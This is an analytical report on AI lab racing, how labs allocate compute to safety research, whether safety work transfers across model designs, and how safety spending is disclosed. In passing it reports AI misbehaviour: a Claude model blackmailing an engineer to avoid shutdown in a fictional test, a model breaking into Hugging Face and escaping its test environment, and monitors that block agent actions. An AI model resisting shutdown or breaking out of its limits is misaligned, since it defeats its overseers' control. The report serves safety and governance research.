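Adding more labs can also make a race more dangerous. In the main version of Gan's model, four labs spend as much as they can on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 percent. Gan reports a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

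Gan tests safety spending most directly by raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, a large drop but still far above the 6 percent under a common rule. The labs respond by putting 75 percent of their computing into capability research, taking computing away from customers. They also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. If each month of safety research yields a quarter more knowledge, the risk falls to 66 percent, rather than the 63 percent it would reach at the old speed.

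The size of this response is doubtful, because the labs in the model earn nothing from serving customers during the race. A real lab that took most of its computing away from customers would soon struggle to pay for that computing. Still, the model shows how a larger safety budget could produce less safety than it seems to.

### What the labs have said and done

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Hassabis answered, "I think so," according to Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*. Amodei agreed, but said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

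Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* takes the same position. The company expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so and everyone could verify it. It thinks a pause by one lab would accomplish much less, because it would mainly change who was in front. Gan's figures support this. If one of the three labs slowed to the common pace and its rivals carried on as before, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 61 percent. Gan finds that the rivals would also slow somewhat, so the actual reduction would be larger, but still much smaller than under a common rule.

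Support for joint action grew during 2026. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed. Its proposals include a temporary pause, a rule that labs may automate AI research only with models that finished training at least about nine months earlier, and a legal limit on each company's risk. In September, Amodei published an essay calling for such a slowdown. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

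These statements don't show which kind of race the labs are in. In the table from Abraham and colleagues, a player facing a shared cost of 10 prefers mutual restraint to mutual acceleration and could sincerely say so in public. But it would still accelerate if its rival held back, because its payoff would be 70 instead of 60. A player facing a cost of 30 would make the same statement, but would hold back if its rival did.

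Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is more informative because it states conditions. Anthropic firmly commits to delaying a model in only two cases, when it has a clear lead or when it has strong evidence that its competitors are containing the risk. Both conditions fit the theory, since a lab with a clear lead has little to fear from preemption and a lab with careful rivals lowers the danger by waiting. The policy contains no firm commitment to delay when a rival is close behind and careless, the case in which Tan's model predicts that nobody will wait.

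Labs have sometimes held back voluntarily. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public in April, and OpenAI announced in August that it had paused its largest training run after one of its models broke into Hugging Face. Tan predicts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", will not slow a race unless it changes the payoffs. OpenAI's pause is only weak evidence against this prediction. A lab that has just lost control of a model may fear lawsuits and regulators, which would directly affect the lab and so change its payoffs. Pausing one training run is also a smaller sacrifice than giving up the race.

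AI labs face strong commercial pressure not to wait. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at valuations in the trillions of dollars and needed ever better models to justify those valuations. Goldman Sachs expected companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Governments add to the pressure. President Trump wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and said he would not slow the technology down.

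In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, five leading AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't address the speed of development and sets no penalties. Gan argues that it may reduce risk by increasing safety effort but will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from moving faster.

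A joint slowdown would also require labs to know what their rivals were building. Labs use new models internally before releasing them, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a longer gap between internal use and release makes restraint harder to sustain. During the gap, a lab can race in secret and build a lead that its rival discovers too late to reverse. When the danger is moderate, restraint lasts only if the gap is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs, such as METR, could shorten it, and disclosure of how labs use their computing power might help too. But evaluators could shorten the gap only if rival labs believed their reports, and Mills writes that some people distrust the evaluators because of their close ties to the industry.

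## Whether safety work can wait, and whether it survives a change of design

A lab loses little by postponing safety work if it can finish that work soon after a danger appears. Starting early is a good hedge only if the results are still useful when the danger arrives, which may be after the industry has switched designs. Much of the disagreement over hedging is therefore about how long safety work takes and how much of it a lab can reuse.

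### How long safety work takes

Some safety work is now very quick. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures in AI models, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks. Each automated researcher searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and tried again. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten failures and beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours.

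Anthropic counted more than 150 attempts in one run to reduce deception in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Running them one after another on a single chip would take about three days of training. The run closed 82 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score, while six experienced researchers closed an average of 20 percent.

Every failure in the study already had a public benchmark, so the agents could quickly tell whether a fix had worked. A lab facing a new danger first has to notice it and build a test for it. Chen and colleagues contrast these ten failures with harder problems, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, where people cannot easily check the answer.

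Success on small models may not carry over to the models that labs sell, either. In an earlier experiment, nine agents tried to train a strong model using only a weaker model's ratings. Anthropic reports that after five days and about $18,000, the agents had recovered 97 percent of the performance otherwise lost by using the weaker model's ratings. According to *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, their method then improved a production version of Claude Sonnet by only half a point, too little to distinguish from chance.

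Fixes for products have taken months. In 2025 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4, released that May, would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down when it acted as an agent in a fictional company. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the search for a remedy. Anthropic released the first model trained with the full set of new techniques, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Anthropic's filters for biology and chemistry requests took at least seven months from early work to activation.

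Research into how models work can take longer. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability researchers now favour work likely to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. If AI took 18 months to go from automating programming to surpassing the best experts, a lab that began the slower work at the start of that period might have results after 6 months, or only at the end.

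### A model of one lab's computing

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) works out when a lab should do its safety research and which of its other activities the computing should come from. The model covers the same 18-month period as Gan's model of racing labs, but it has only one lab. The lab's stock of computing doubles every six months. At "full speed" the lab gives 50 percent of it to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers.

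An imaginary regulator chooses the shares. It wants the lowest possible chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, but it limits how much service customers lose and how long any new ability is delayed. The lab has no aims of its own, so the model can suggest what a regulator should want but doesn't predict what a lab would do.

The inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed come from the AI Futures Project example also used in the racing model. Gan assumed the three shares. Gan derived the productivity of safety research from another judgement in that example, which Gan took to mean that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent.

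Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end:

speed of capability = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

Here K is the stock of computing and x is the share used for capability research. The term φ(F) measures how productive the current model is as a researcher, and it rises tenfold over the period. Gan sets ε at ½, so halving the research share slows progress by 29 percent. Halving it for the whole period would delay the end by 4.1 months.

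Safety research builds up knowledge, S, at a rate that depends on its share of computing, s:

growth of S = σ × y(s), where y(s) = ½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

When a lab is learning at full speed, half of that learning needs no dedicated computing because it comes from studying models the lab has released. The other half needs dedicated computing, which has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The fitted value of σ is 0.086 a month.

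The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, if none has happened yet:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of capability] × e^(−S)

The first term in the brackets is the hazard from using a model of a given ability for another month, and the second is the hazard from training a more capable one. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion. At the full-speed share, a year of safety research cuts all later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

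### Why early safety work protects more

Suppose the hazard adds up to 0.2 over the first six months, 0.4 over the next six and 0.8 over the last six, and one burst of safety research can halve all later hazard. These numbers are invented, but their total is close to that in Gan's scenario.

| When the lab does the research | Total hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.7 | 50% |
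| After six months | 0.8 | 55% |
| After twelve months | 1.0 | 63% |
| Never | 1.4 | 75% |

The lab still does best to finish the research early, even though most of the danger comes late, because what it learns protects it for the rest of the period. Waiting six months does only modest damage here, since little of the danger has arrived by then.

Customers also lose less when safety research is done early. By the end of Gan's full-speed period, the lab has eight times as much computing as at the start, and its models provide service of ten times the quality. Giving up a tenth of the computing in the first month therefore takes far less from customers than giving up a tenth in the last.

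In the main results, the regulator may reduce customers' service by 11.5 percent over the period, or about 2.1 months of average service. Taking computing only from customers does not delay new abilities. The table shows what this reduction achieves in the main scenario and in a second one that starts from a 25 percent chance.

| Safety's share of computing | Chance of catastrophe in the 75% scenario | In the 25% scenario |
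|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% | 16.3% |
| Over a third at first, falling in stages to 5% | 51.0% | 13.8% |

Customers lose the same amount in the last two rows, so better timing alone lowers the risk by nearly 7 percentage points in the main scenario. A regulator could get most of this benefit with a simple schedule. If safety got 25.8 percent of computing until capability was three tenths of the way to the endpoint and 5 percent after that, the chance would be 52.1 percent.

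### When waiting could still pay

Gan finds that safety's share of computing should generally shrink relative to the customers' share over the period, but the opposite could be right if safety research improved fast enough. In the model, the value of service grows with the square root of its quality, and quality rises tenfold. Safety research would therefore have to become more than 3.16 times as productive (the square root of ten) to justify shifting computing towards it over time. Even that might not be enough, since there is less danger left to prevent each month.

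Results from the automated researchers suggest that such a rise is possible. Gan's main scenario assumes that better models make capability research ten times as fast but safety research no faster, which favours early safety work. Still, if we put a tenfold rise in safety productivity into Gan's condition and let the danger build up as it does at full speed, the advice doesn't change at any point in the period.

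An equally important assumption in the model is that safety learning depends on safety's share of computing, so the lab learns no more per month from 5 percent of a stock that has grown eightfold than from 5 percent of the original stock. If the learning that uses computing grew instead with the square root of the actual amount, growth in the stock would no longer be a reason to act early. By a rough calculation, that change and a tenfold rise in productivity would together favour increasing safety's share relative to the customers' early in the period.

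A lab that expects both changes has a serious reason to hold back some safety computing. But AI may speed up some parts of safety work much more than others. Chen and colleagues cite an argument that automated researchers can be dangerous on problems where people judge the results poorly, because people miss errors. If those problems account for most of the danger, faster progress on measurable failures would raise the productivity of safety work by less than the benchmarks suggest.

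### Whether customers or research should give up the computing

Gan's regulator can also get computing for safety by cutting capability research. New abilities then arrive more slowly, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each one but also prolongs the danger at each level. In the main scenario, the extra preparation matters more than the longer exposure. Starting from the constant 14.8 percent share, computing taken from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than the same amount taken from customers. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive, the longer exposure would matter more, and it would be better to take the computing from customers.

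Slower research also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models and for the computing that research will free up when the period ends. The harm from the second delay depends on how much of that computing could serve them. Gan puts the threshold at a customer share of 63.5 percent of all computing after the period ends. If customers could use all the freed computing, their share would be 95 percent, well above the threshold, so the computing for extra safety work should come from them. If they could use no more than their original 45 percent, some should come from capability research too.

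At this budget the choice makes little difference. Even in the second case, the best schedule that cuts research lowers the chance of catastrophe to 50.1 percent, compared with 51.0 percent for the best one that doesn't. With a budget six times as large, there is little computing left to take from customers, and research cuts become much more useful. The best schedule without research cuts lowers the chance to 30.0 percent, while the best with them lowers it to 21.1 percent in the first case and 14.5 percent in the second.

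The answer also changes if research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, because each cut then causes so little delay that research should contribute whatever compute customers could use. Gan calculates from Anthropic's S-1 that at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers, and concludes that Anthropic should fund extra safety work from capability research. But that 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64 percent.

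The conclusion also depends on how quickly extra service loses value to customers. If each additional unit were worth as much as the last, customers should pay in both cases. If that value fell much faster than Gan assumes, research should contribute in both cases. Nobody can settle this choice from a lab's accounts alone.

### Fixing a safety share before knowing how well it works

Gan's last exercise most resembles the problem a hedging lab faces, because the regulator has to fix constant shares before it learns how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities. In some, safety research is a quarter, half, or one and a half times as productive as in the main scenario. In others, it improves as AI improves, its results fade, or the danger continues after the period ends. In three, safety work also makes models more capable, advancing capability a fifth as much per unit of computing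 as capability research does.

The regulator chooses the shares that keep its worst mistake as small as possible, giving safety 14.5 percent and leaving capability research at 50 percent. The table shows how these shares perform when customers could use all the freed computing. The last column compares the result with the best constant shares the regulator could have chosen had it known the truth.

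| What turns out to be true | Chance of catastrophe at full speed | With the fixed shares | Cost of not knowing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0.0 |
| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0.0 |
| Safety research is half as productive | 93.5% | 88.4% | 0.0 |
| Safety research is 1.5 times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% | 0.0 |
| Early results lose half their protection by the end | 87.4% | 77.1% | 0.0 |
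| Safety work also advances capability | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.4 |

In the ten possibilities where safety work doesn't advance capability, not knowing which one is true never makes the result more than 0.28 percentage points worse at any of the budgets Gan tried. The regulator knows in advance how much service customers will lose under each choice of shares, because that doesn't depend on whether the research succeeds. Among the choices within its budget, the ranking barely changes with how productive safety research is.

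When safety work also advances capability, better models arrive sooner and customers lose less than expected, so the regulator should have spent more on safety work. With the same budget, the loss from not knowing reaches 5.9 points in the worst case. Finding out whether safety work has this spillover would eliminate that loss, but finding out whether safety research is weak would not change it.

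This weakens the argument that a lab should postpone safety work until it knows how effective the work will be. But the result depends heavily on Gan's assumption that the regulator has already decided how much service to sacrifice. In the second row, the fixed shares reduce customers' service by 11.5 percent and the risk by about one point. No constant share within the regulator's limit would do noticeably better, so the loss from not knowing is zero. A lab that learned its safety work did so little might prefer to cut its safety budget and use the computing for something else, or to stop development altogether. If it could change its total budget in this way, waiting to find out might be valuable.

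Gan also compares the fixed shares only with other fixed shares. A regulator that adjusted its spending as evidence came in might do better than any of them, but the exercise doesn't measure by how much.

The row in which early results fade is the closest match to a change of design. It suggests that a lab should not reduce its safety share just because some of what it learns will become obsolete. In the model, however, all safety knowledge fades gradually and at the same rate, whereas a new design could suddenly make some methods useless and leave others intact.

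### Which methods could survive a new design

The value of starting early depends heavily on how much of the work survives a change of design. In the earlier example of four equally likely designs, preparing for one of them in advance was worthwhile only if the expected harm during the delay exceeded 30, assuming the safeguards were useless for the other three. Suppose instead that part of the work carries over to any design and reduces both the later cost and the harm in proportion.

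| Share of the work that carries over | Expected harm above which early work pays |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| A quarter | 12.9 |
| Half | 6 |
| Three quarters | 2.3 |

Work that is only half reusable can therefore be worth starting early even when the expected harm is modest. The next table groups current methods by what they depend on. The grouping is based on how the methods work, and tests on new designs could show that parts of it are wrong.

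| Safety work | What it depends on | Likely effect of a new design |
|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights and isolating tests | Computers and networks | Keeps most of its value |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Tasks the system can attempt, and results people can check | Keeps most of its value if the new system can do the same tasks |
| Filtering requests and monitoring actions | Recognisable requests, answers and actions | The lab can reuse its examples but may have to retrain the filters |
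| Training on written principles and examples | A model that learns from text | The text survives, though the training method may not |
| Interpretability tools | The model's internal structure | The lab has to refit the tools and may have to replace them |

The first two kinds mostly carry over to a new design because they don't depend on how the model works inside. A test of whether a system can break into a computer network, for instance, measures only what the system did. Training and interpretability change or examine the model's internals, so they are more design-specific. Some oversight also depends on models reasoning in text that people can read.

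A method can also outlast the tool a lab builds with it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a tool that reads the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. They sort the model's internal activity at each layer into clusters, calculate an approximate link between each cluster and the model's output, and discard the clusters that give poor readings. This produces one fixed calculation for each layer. A lab needs to repeat this fitting for each new model, even if the design stays the same. The method could work on other designs with a similar series of layers, but it might make little sense for a system organised differently.

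Outsiders have trouble judging even the smaller changes, because labs keep many details of their designs secret. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) says that nobody outside the labs knows whether recent techniques for understanding individual neurons apply to unpublished designs, but expects at least some of the work to transfer directly. That might change if fully recurrent networks, which process a text piece by piece while updating a running memory, became the norm.

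In 2024 Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose tested part of this question by applying three interpretability methods designed for transformers, the kind of network behind today's leading language models, to two families of recurrent networks, Mamba and RWKV. One method steers a model's answers by altering its internal activity, another reads its predictions at intermediate layers, and the third tries to recover correct answers from a model trained to give false ones. Most of the methods worked on the recurrent networks, and the researchers could improve some of them by using the networks' running memory.

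This is encouraging for a lab that expects a moderate change of design. But the recurrent networks still had layers and learned by predicting text, so the result is weaker evidence about a world model trained on video.

### Whether alignment training carries over

Alignment training can lose its effect even if the model's design doesn't change. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all its safety examples were ordinary chats. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this was enough while people mainly talked to models, but left a gap once models began using tools and acting on their own. The blackmail in the fictional company was one result.

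Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in dilemmas similar to those in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The model's average rate of misbehaviour in the tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the AI explaining its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. But training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits, so the better test results could lead the lab to overlook a problem that remained.

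Another set of examples, in which a person rather than the AI faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice, brought the same improvement as the best direct training with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better in a broader audit. In one experiment, training on fictional stories about AIs acting well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In further experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

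Lindsey is less hopeful, writing in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most direct training generalized poorly. Some other methods did better, but mostly in experiments on older, mid-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale, and that other labs' models might respond differently.

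Both accounts concern transfer from one situation to another while the underlying design stays much the same. A method that transfers this way could still fail on a new design. A method could also work across designs but not across situations, if the same training shaped behaviour in chats on every design but did not shape what agents did on any of them.

A lab could easily keep the training text. The set of advice examples contained only about 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), so trying it on any new design that learned from text would take little computing power. But much of the effort went into comparing many versions of the data to see what worked. In one comparison, skipping the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution raised the rate of misbehaviour from about 1 percent to 19 percent. A lab that changed designs would have to repeat at least some of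 those comparisons before it could trust the old examples.

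## What the record of safety spending shows

Labs publish very little about what they spend on safety. The clearest figure covers one lab for one week, and it measures computing power, not money. The other public numbers come from partial costs, a broken promise and a few proposals, and almost no two of them measure the same thing.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work had taken about 6 percent of its AI research and development computing in the week of 13 to 20 July. The estimate appeared in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, alongside figures on how much of the company's research AI now does and how closely people oversee its agents. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers compute "among the most verifiable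 inputs" to AI research and therefore thinks tracking it could help enforce a slowdown.

The figure is a share of research computing, so it leaves out the computing that served customers, salaries, physical security, and the sales a lab loses while a finished model waits for more tests. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, so the share does not directly measure effort. For example, if a lab spends 60 percent of its budget on research computing and 40 percent on researchers, and safety gets 6 percent of the computing and a quarter of the researchers, then safety gets 13.6 percent of the budget.

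Some work is hard to classify. One Anthropic system checks its agents' actions before they happen. In August, Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions and found that this system had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and passes the 50 or so most worrying to people. Most readers would call this safety work, but a lab could reasonably record the computing it uses as safety research, a product safeguard or part of the cost of running agents.

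A single week is weak evidence even for the lab it describes. Suppose safety teams do the same work each week, using 6 units. Their share is 7.5 percent in a quiet week, when all research uses 80 units, but 4.3 percent in a week when a large training run raises the total to 140. The week in July may also have been unusual. It began twelve days after Anthropic restored the two models that the US government had forced it to withdraw, and the company had recently moved staff from other teams to safeguards.

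Comparisons with earlier or later weeks will be difficult too, because AI is taking over more of the research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. If agents replace people in safety research faster than in other research, safety's share of computing will rise even if the lab does no more safety work.

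Safety's share of research computing probably amounts to a large sum, though it looks small as a percentage. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, more than half of it on research and development. If safety work used 6 percent of the research computing throughout, it used between $270 million and $530 million worth in six months.

### What the other labs have disclosed

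OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the compute overhead of its new monitoring, about 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored. 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai, adds that the overhead varies considerably between training and evaluation tasks. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot convert the figure into a share of its total compute. According to The Next Web, a spokesperson said that the cost of monitoring reflects internal research and that OpenAI will not pass it on to customers.

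Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published any comparable figure. Company accounts are unlikely to provide one, because American accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development expense but not how much of it went to safety. Analysts who searched Anthropic's S-1 for its compute commitments, which came to about $900 billion, do not seem to have reported a separate figure for safety.

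Even if a lab published how much computing it uses for safety, that figure would leave out other important parts of its safety investment, such as experienced staff. In August, when OpenAI was putting more computing into monitoring, Axios reported that several senior alignment staff and the head of ethics had left, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's safety investment would have appeared to rise if measured in chips, even though the number of experienced people working on safety might have fallen.

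### The pledge of 20 percent and the call for a third

The best-known promise of computing power for safety research came from OpenAI in July 2023. The company pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, to a new team that would work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Later that month Jeremy Kahn of Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20 percent.

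The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and the lab has acquired far more since. Suppose a lab had 100 units of computing in 2023 and set aside 20 of them. If its total then grew sixteenfold, roughly as OpenAI's did in the two years before May 2026, those 20 units would be 1.25 percent of the new total of 1,600. A lab with 1,600 units that used two-thirds of them for research, and gave safety 6 percent of that research share, would be giving it 64 units. Anthropic's smaller percentage in 2026 could therefore represent far more computing than OpenAI's larger one in 2023.

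*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper by 25 researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, made a larger demand. Published in *Science* in May 2024, it called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

Comparing Anthropic's 6 percent with the third that Bengio and colleagues proposed suggests that Anthropic probably falls short, but not by how much. The 6 percent is a share of computing, while the proposal was for a share of budgets, which include salaries. The proposal also covered ethical use, which is broader than preventing severe harm. In the invented lab above, safety gets 13.6 percent of the budget. To reach a third without changing its share of computing, safety would need nearly three-quarters of the researchers, far more than it has now.

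The 5 percent that Gan assumed for safety looks close to Anthropic's estimate, but Gan's figure is a share of all the lab's computing, including what serves customers, so the similarity doesn't confirm either number.

### What counts as capability work

Spillovers also make safety shares hard to compare. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a rule for what counts as capability work. They want to slow AI progress by limiting the computing power companies use to improve capabilities, and such a limit needs a definition that companies can't easily get around.

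They want cuts to the computing covered by the definition to substantially slow AI progress, even when companies relabel or adjust their projects to escape the limit. They also want reasonable experts to mostly agree on which side of the line a project falls, even if they disagree about how useful it is.

Counting everything a company does as capability work would meet all three conditions. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower definition because companies could use the computing they save to improve safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. Their definition therefore leaves out some narrow safety research and product development. In doubtful cases, they would rather call harmless work "capabilities" than let work that speeds up AI escape the limit. They also ignore activities that use little computing, since misclassifying them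 would hardly matter.

These choices make sense for a speed limit but produce a low count of safety work. Suppose a lab uses 85 percent of its research computing on projects that only make models more capable, 4 percent on projects that only make them safer, and 11 percent on projects that do both, such as training on human ratings. Safety's share is 4 percent if the mixed projects are excluded and 15 percent if they are included. Westover and Sheffield suggest that regulators could drop the exemption for narrow safety work if it proved too hard to police. The official count of safety research would then be zero even at a lab that did a lot of it.

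For a study of safety spending, it would be best if labs reported the 11 units separately. A lab that doesn't should at least use the same rule every year, because otherwise a change in its accounts could look like a change in its priorities.

### The plan for audited disclosures

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, wants labs to publish regular accounts of how they use their computing power and have outsiders check them. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan for slowing AI development needs such accounts. A company that promises to delay a training run or monitor its agents could break the promise on computers nobody is watching. Auditors therefore have to check that the computers they can see do what the company claims and that the company has no others.

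Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a procedure in four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with details such as who ran it, on which kind of chip, for how long and with what data.
2. It converts the different chips to a common unit, sorts the jobs into capability work and everything else, and estimates how much capacity stood idle. Both people and AI do the sorting, and work that helps both safety and capability counts as capability.
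3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 projects from outside the capability category. It picks these at random, giving larger projects a greater chance of selection.
4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

The sample of 30 would catch most large deceptions but miss most small ones. A mislabelled project that used 10 percent of the computing outside the capability category would have about a 96 percent chance of appearing in the sample. One that used 1 percent would have about a 26 percent chance.

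Dean and Larsen illustrate the disclosure with an example of a lab's computing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), on the AI Futures Project's blog, shows the same lab after it has moved computing away from capability research. Both examples are made up, and nobody has measured a lab this way.

| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
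| Serving customers, where the results also feed training | 2% | 1% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that makes models more able | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first column shows that one lab could honestly give several figures for safety's share of its computing. If all of its other research concerns safety, that research takes 4 percent of total computing, or 6 percent of research computing. Counting the filters as well raises safety's share of the total to 8 percent.

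In the second column, safety's share of research computing rises to 37 percent, above the third that Bengio and colleagues asked for. The amount of safety research nearly triples, but most of the increase in share comes from the cut in capability research. If the lab had given all the freed computing to customers, safety's share would still have risen from 6 to 17 percent with no extra safety experiments. A record of safety investment therefore needs to include amounts as well as shares.

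Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability work at 15 percent of computing from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They doubt that a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to put more durable rules in place.

The plan would be better at checking such a cap than at measuring safety. Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent with extra precautions, even if a company tried hard to mislead them. If that means 6 percent of all computing, the error would hardly matter for checking whether capability work had fallen from 66 percent to 20. But it would be larger than the 4 percent that the lab in the example uses for other research.

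Dean and Larsen also worry about executives who lie, staff who hide things from their executives, and companies that technically obey the definitions while defeating their purpose. They recommend publishing the figures in documents that carry a penalty for misreporting, first the safety frameworks that California requires of frontier labs and later financial statements. Anthropic plans to move partway in this direction by bringing in evaluators from several outside organisations, giving them access comparable to its internal risk teams', and having them monitor measures like the ones it published in September.

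### Other causes of the same spending

None of these figures shows whether hedging affects safety investment, because nobody can observe what the same lab would have spent if it had held different beliefs. Anthropic's 6 percent could be 3 points higher or lower than it would have been if the company were sure which design would win.

A longer record would help, since the possible causes of safety spending should leave different traces in it.

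| Cause | What a detailed record should show |
|---|---|
| Law | Increases at every lab the law covers, around the date it takes effect |
| Liability | Increases after lawsuits or court rulings, mainly on harms that a court could trace to the lab |
| Customers | More spending on faults that buyers notice, and less on filters that annoy them |
| Founders' beliefs | Lasting differences between labs, with changes when the leaders change |
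| Incidents | A sudden increase at the lab that had the accident, perhaps with smaller ones at its rivals |
| Hedging | A change when the odds on rival designs change, without a new law or accident |

The most direct evidence links safety spending to incidents. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked a model's escape from its test environment to OpenAI's pause and its shift of resources towards safety. But OpenAI also cited Astra's hacking ability, and because it was preparing to sell shares, it could have feared a reputation for losing control of its models.

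Some people doubted the stated motive. In the Yicai article, Liu Xiaojie mentions online commentators who suspected that a lab could use safety to explain away a disappointing training run, and points out that outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. The article also reports that some investors were unhappy with OpenAI's growth. OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. These figures don't show that the pause was insincere, but a researcher who found a jump in OpenAI's safety share in August would have to rule out that capability research had shrunk for some other reason.

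Laws may change what labs publish before they change what labs spend. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* mentions several recent state laws that require companies to describe their safety practices publicly. A lab can comply by writing down what it already does. Liability could affect spending more, but courts often judge a company's care partly by what is normal in its industry, which would give a lab a reason to match its rivals but not to exceed them.

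Founders' beliefs particularly complicate comparisons between labs. In Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), its president, Daniela Amodei, describes the company's charter as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a generally critical essay, credits the company with taking bold stands, some at substantial cost, and with a relatively strong though inadequate safety culture. If Anthropic turned out to spend more on safety than a lab that hedged less, its founders' beliefs might explain the whole difference. Those beliefs could also have caused the hedging, since people who worry about being wrong may be more inclined both to hedge and to spend on safety.

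### A study that could separate the causes

Researchers could learn more by following several labs through a sudden change in beliefs about which design will win. A breakthrough by a rival design would be a poor test because a powerful new kind of model would also bring new dangers. Labs might spend more on safety because of those dangers, regardless of which design they expected to win.

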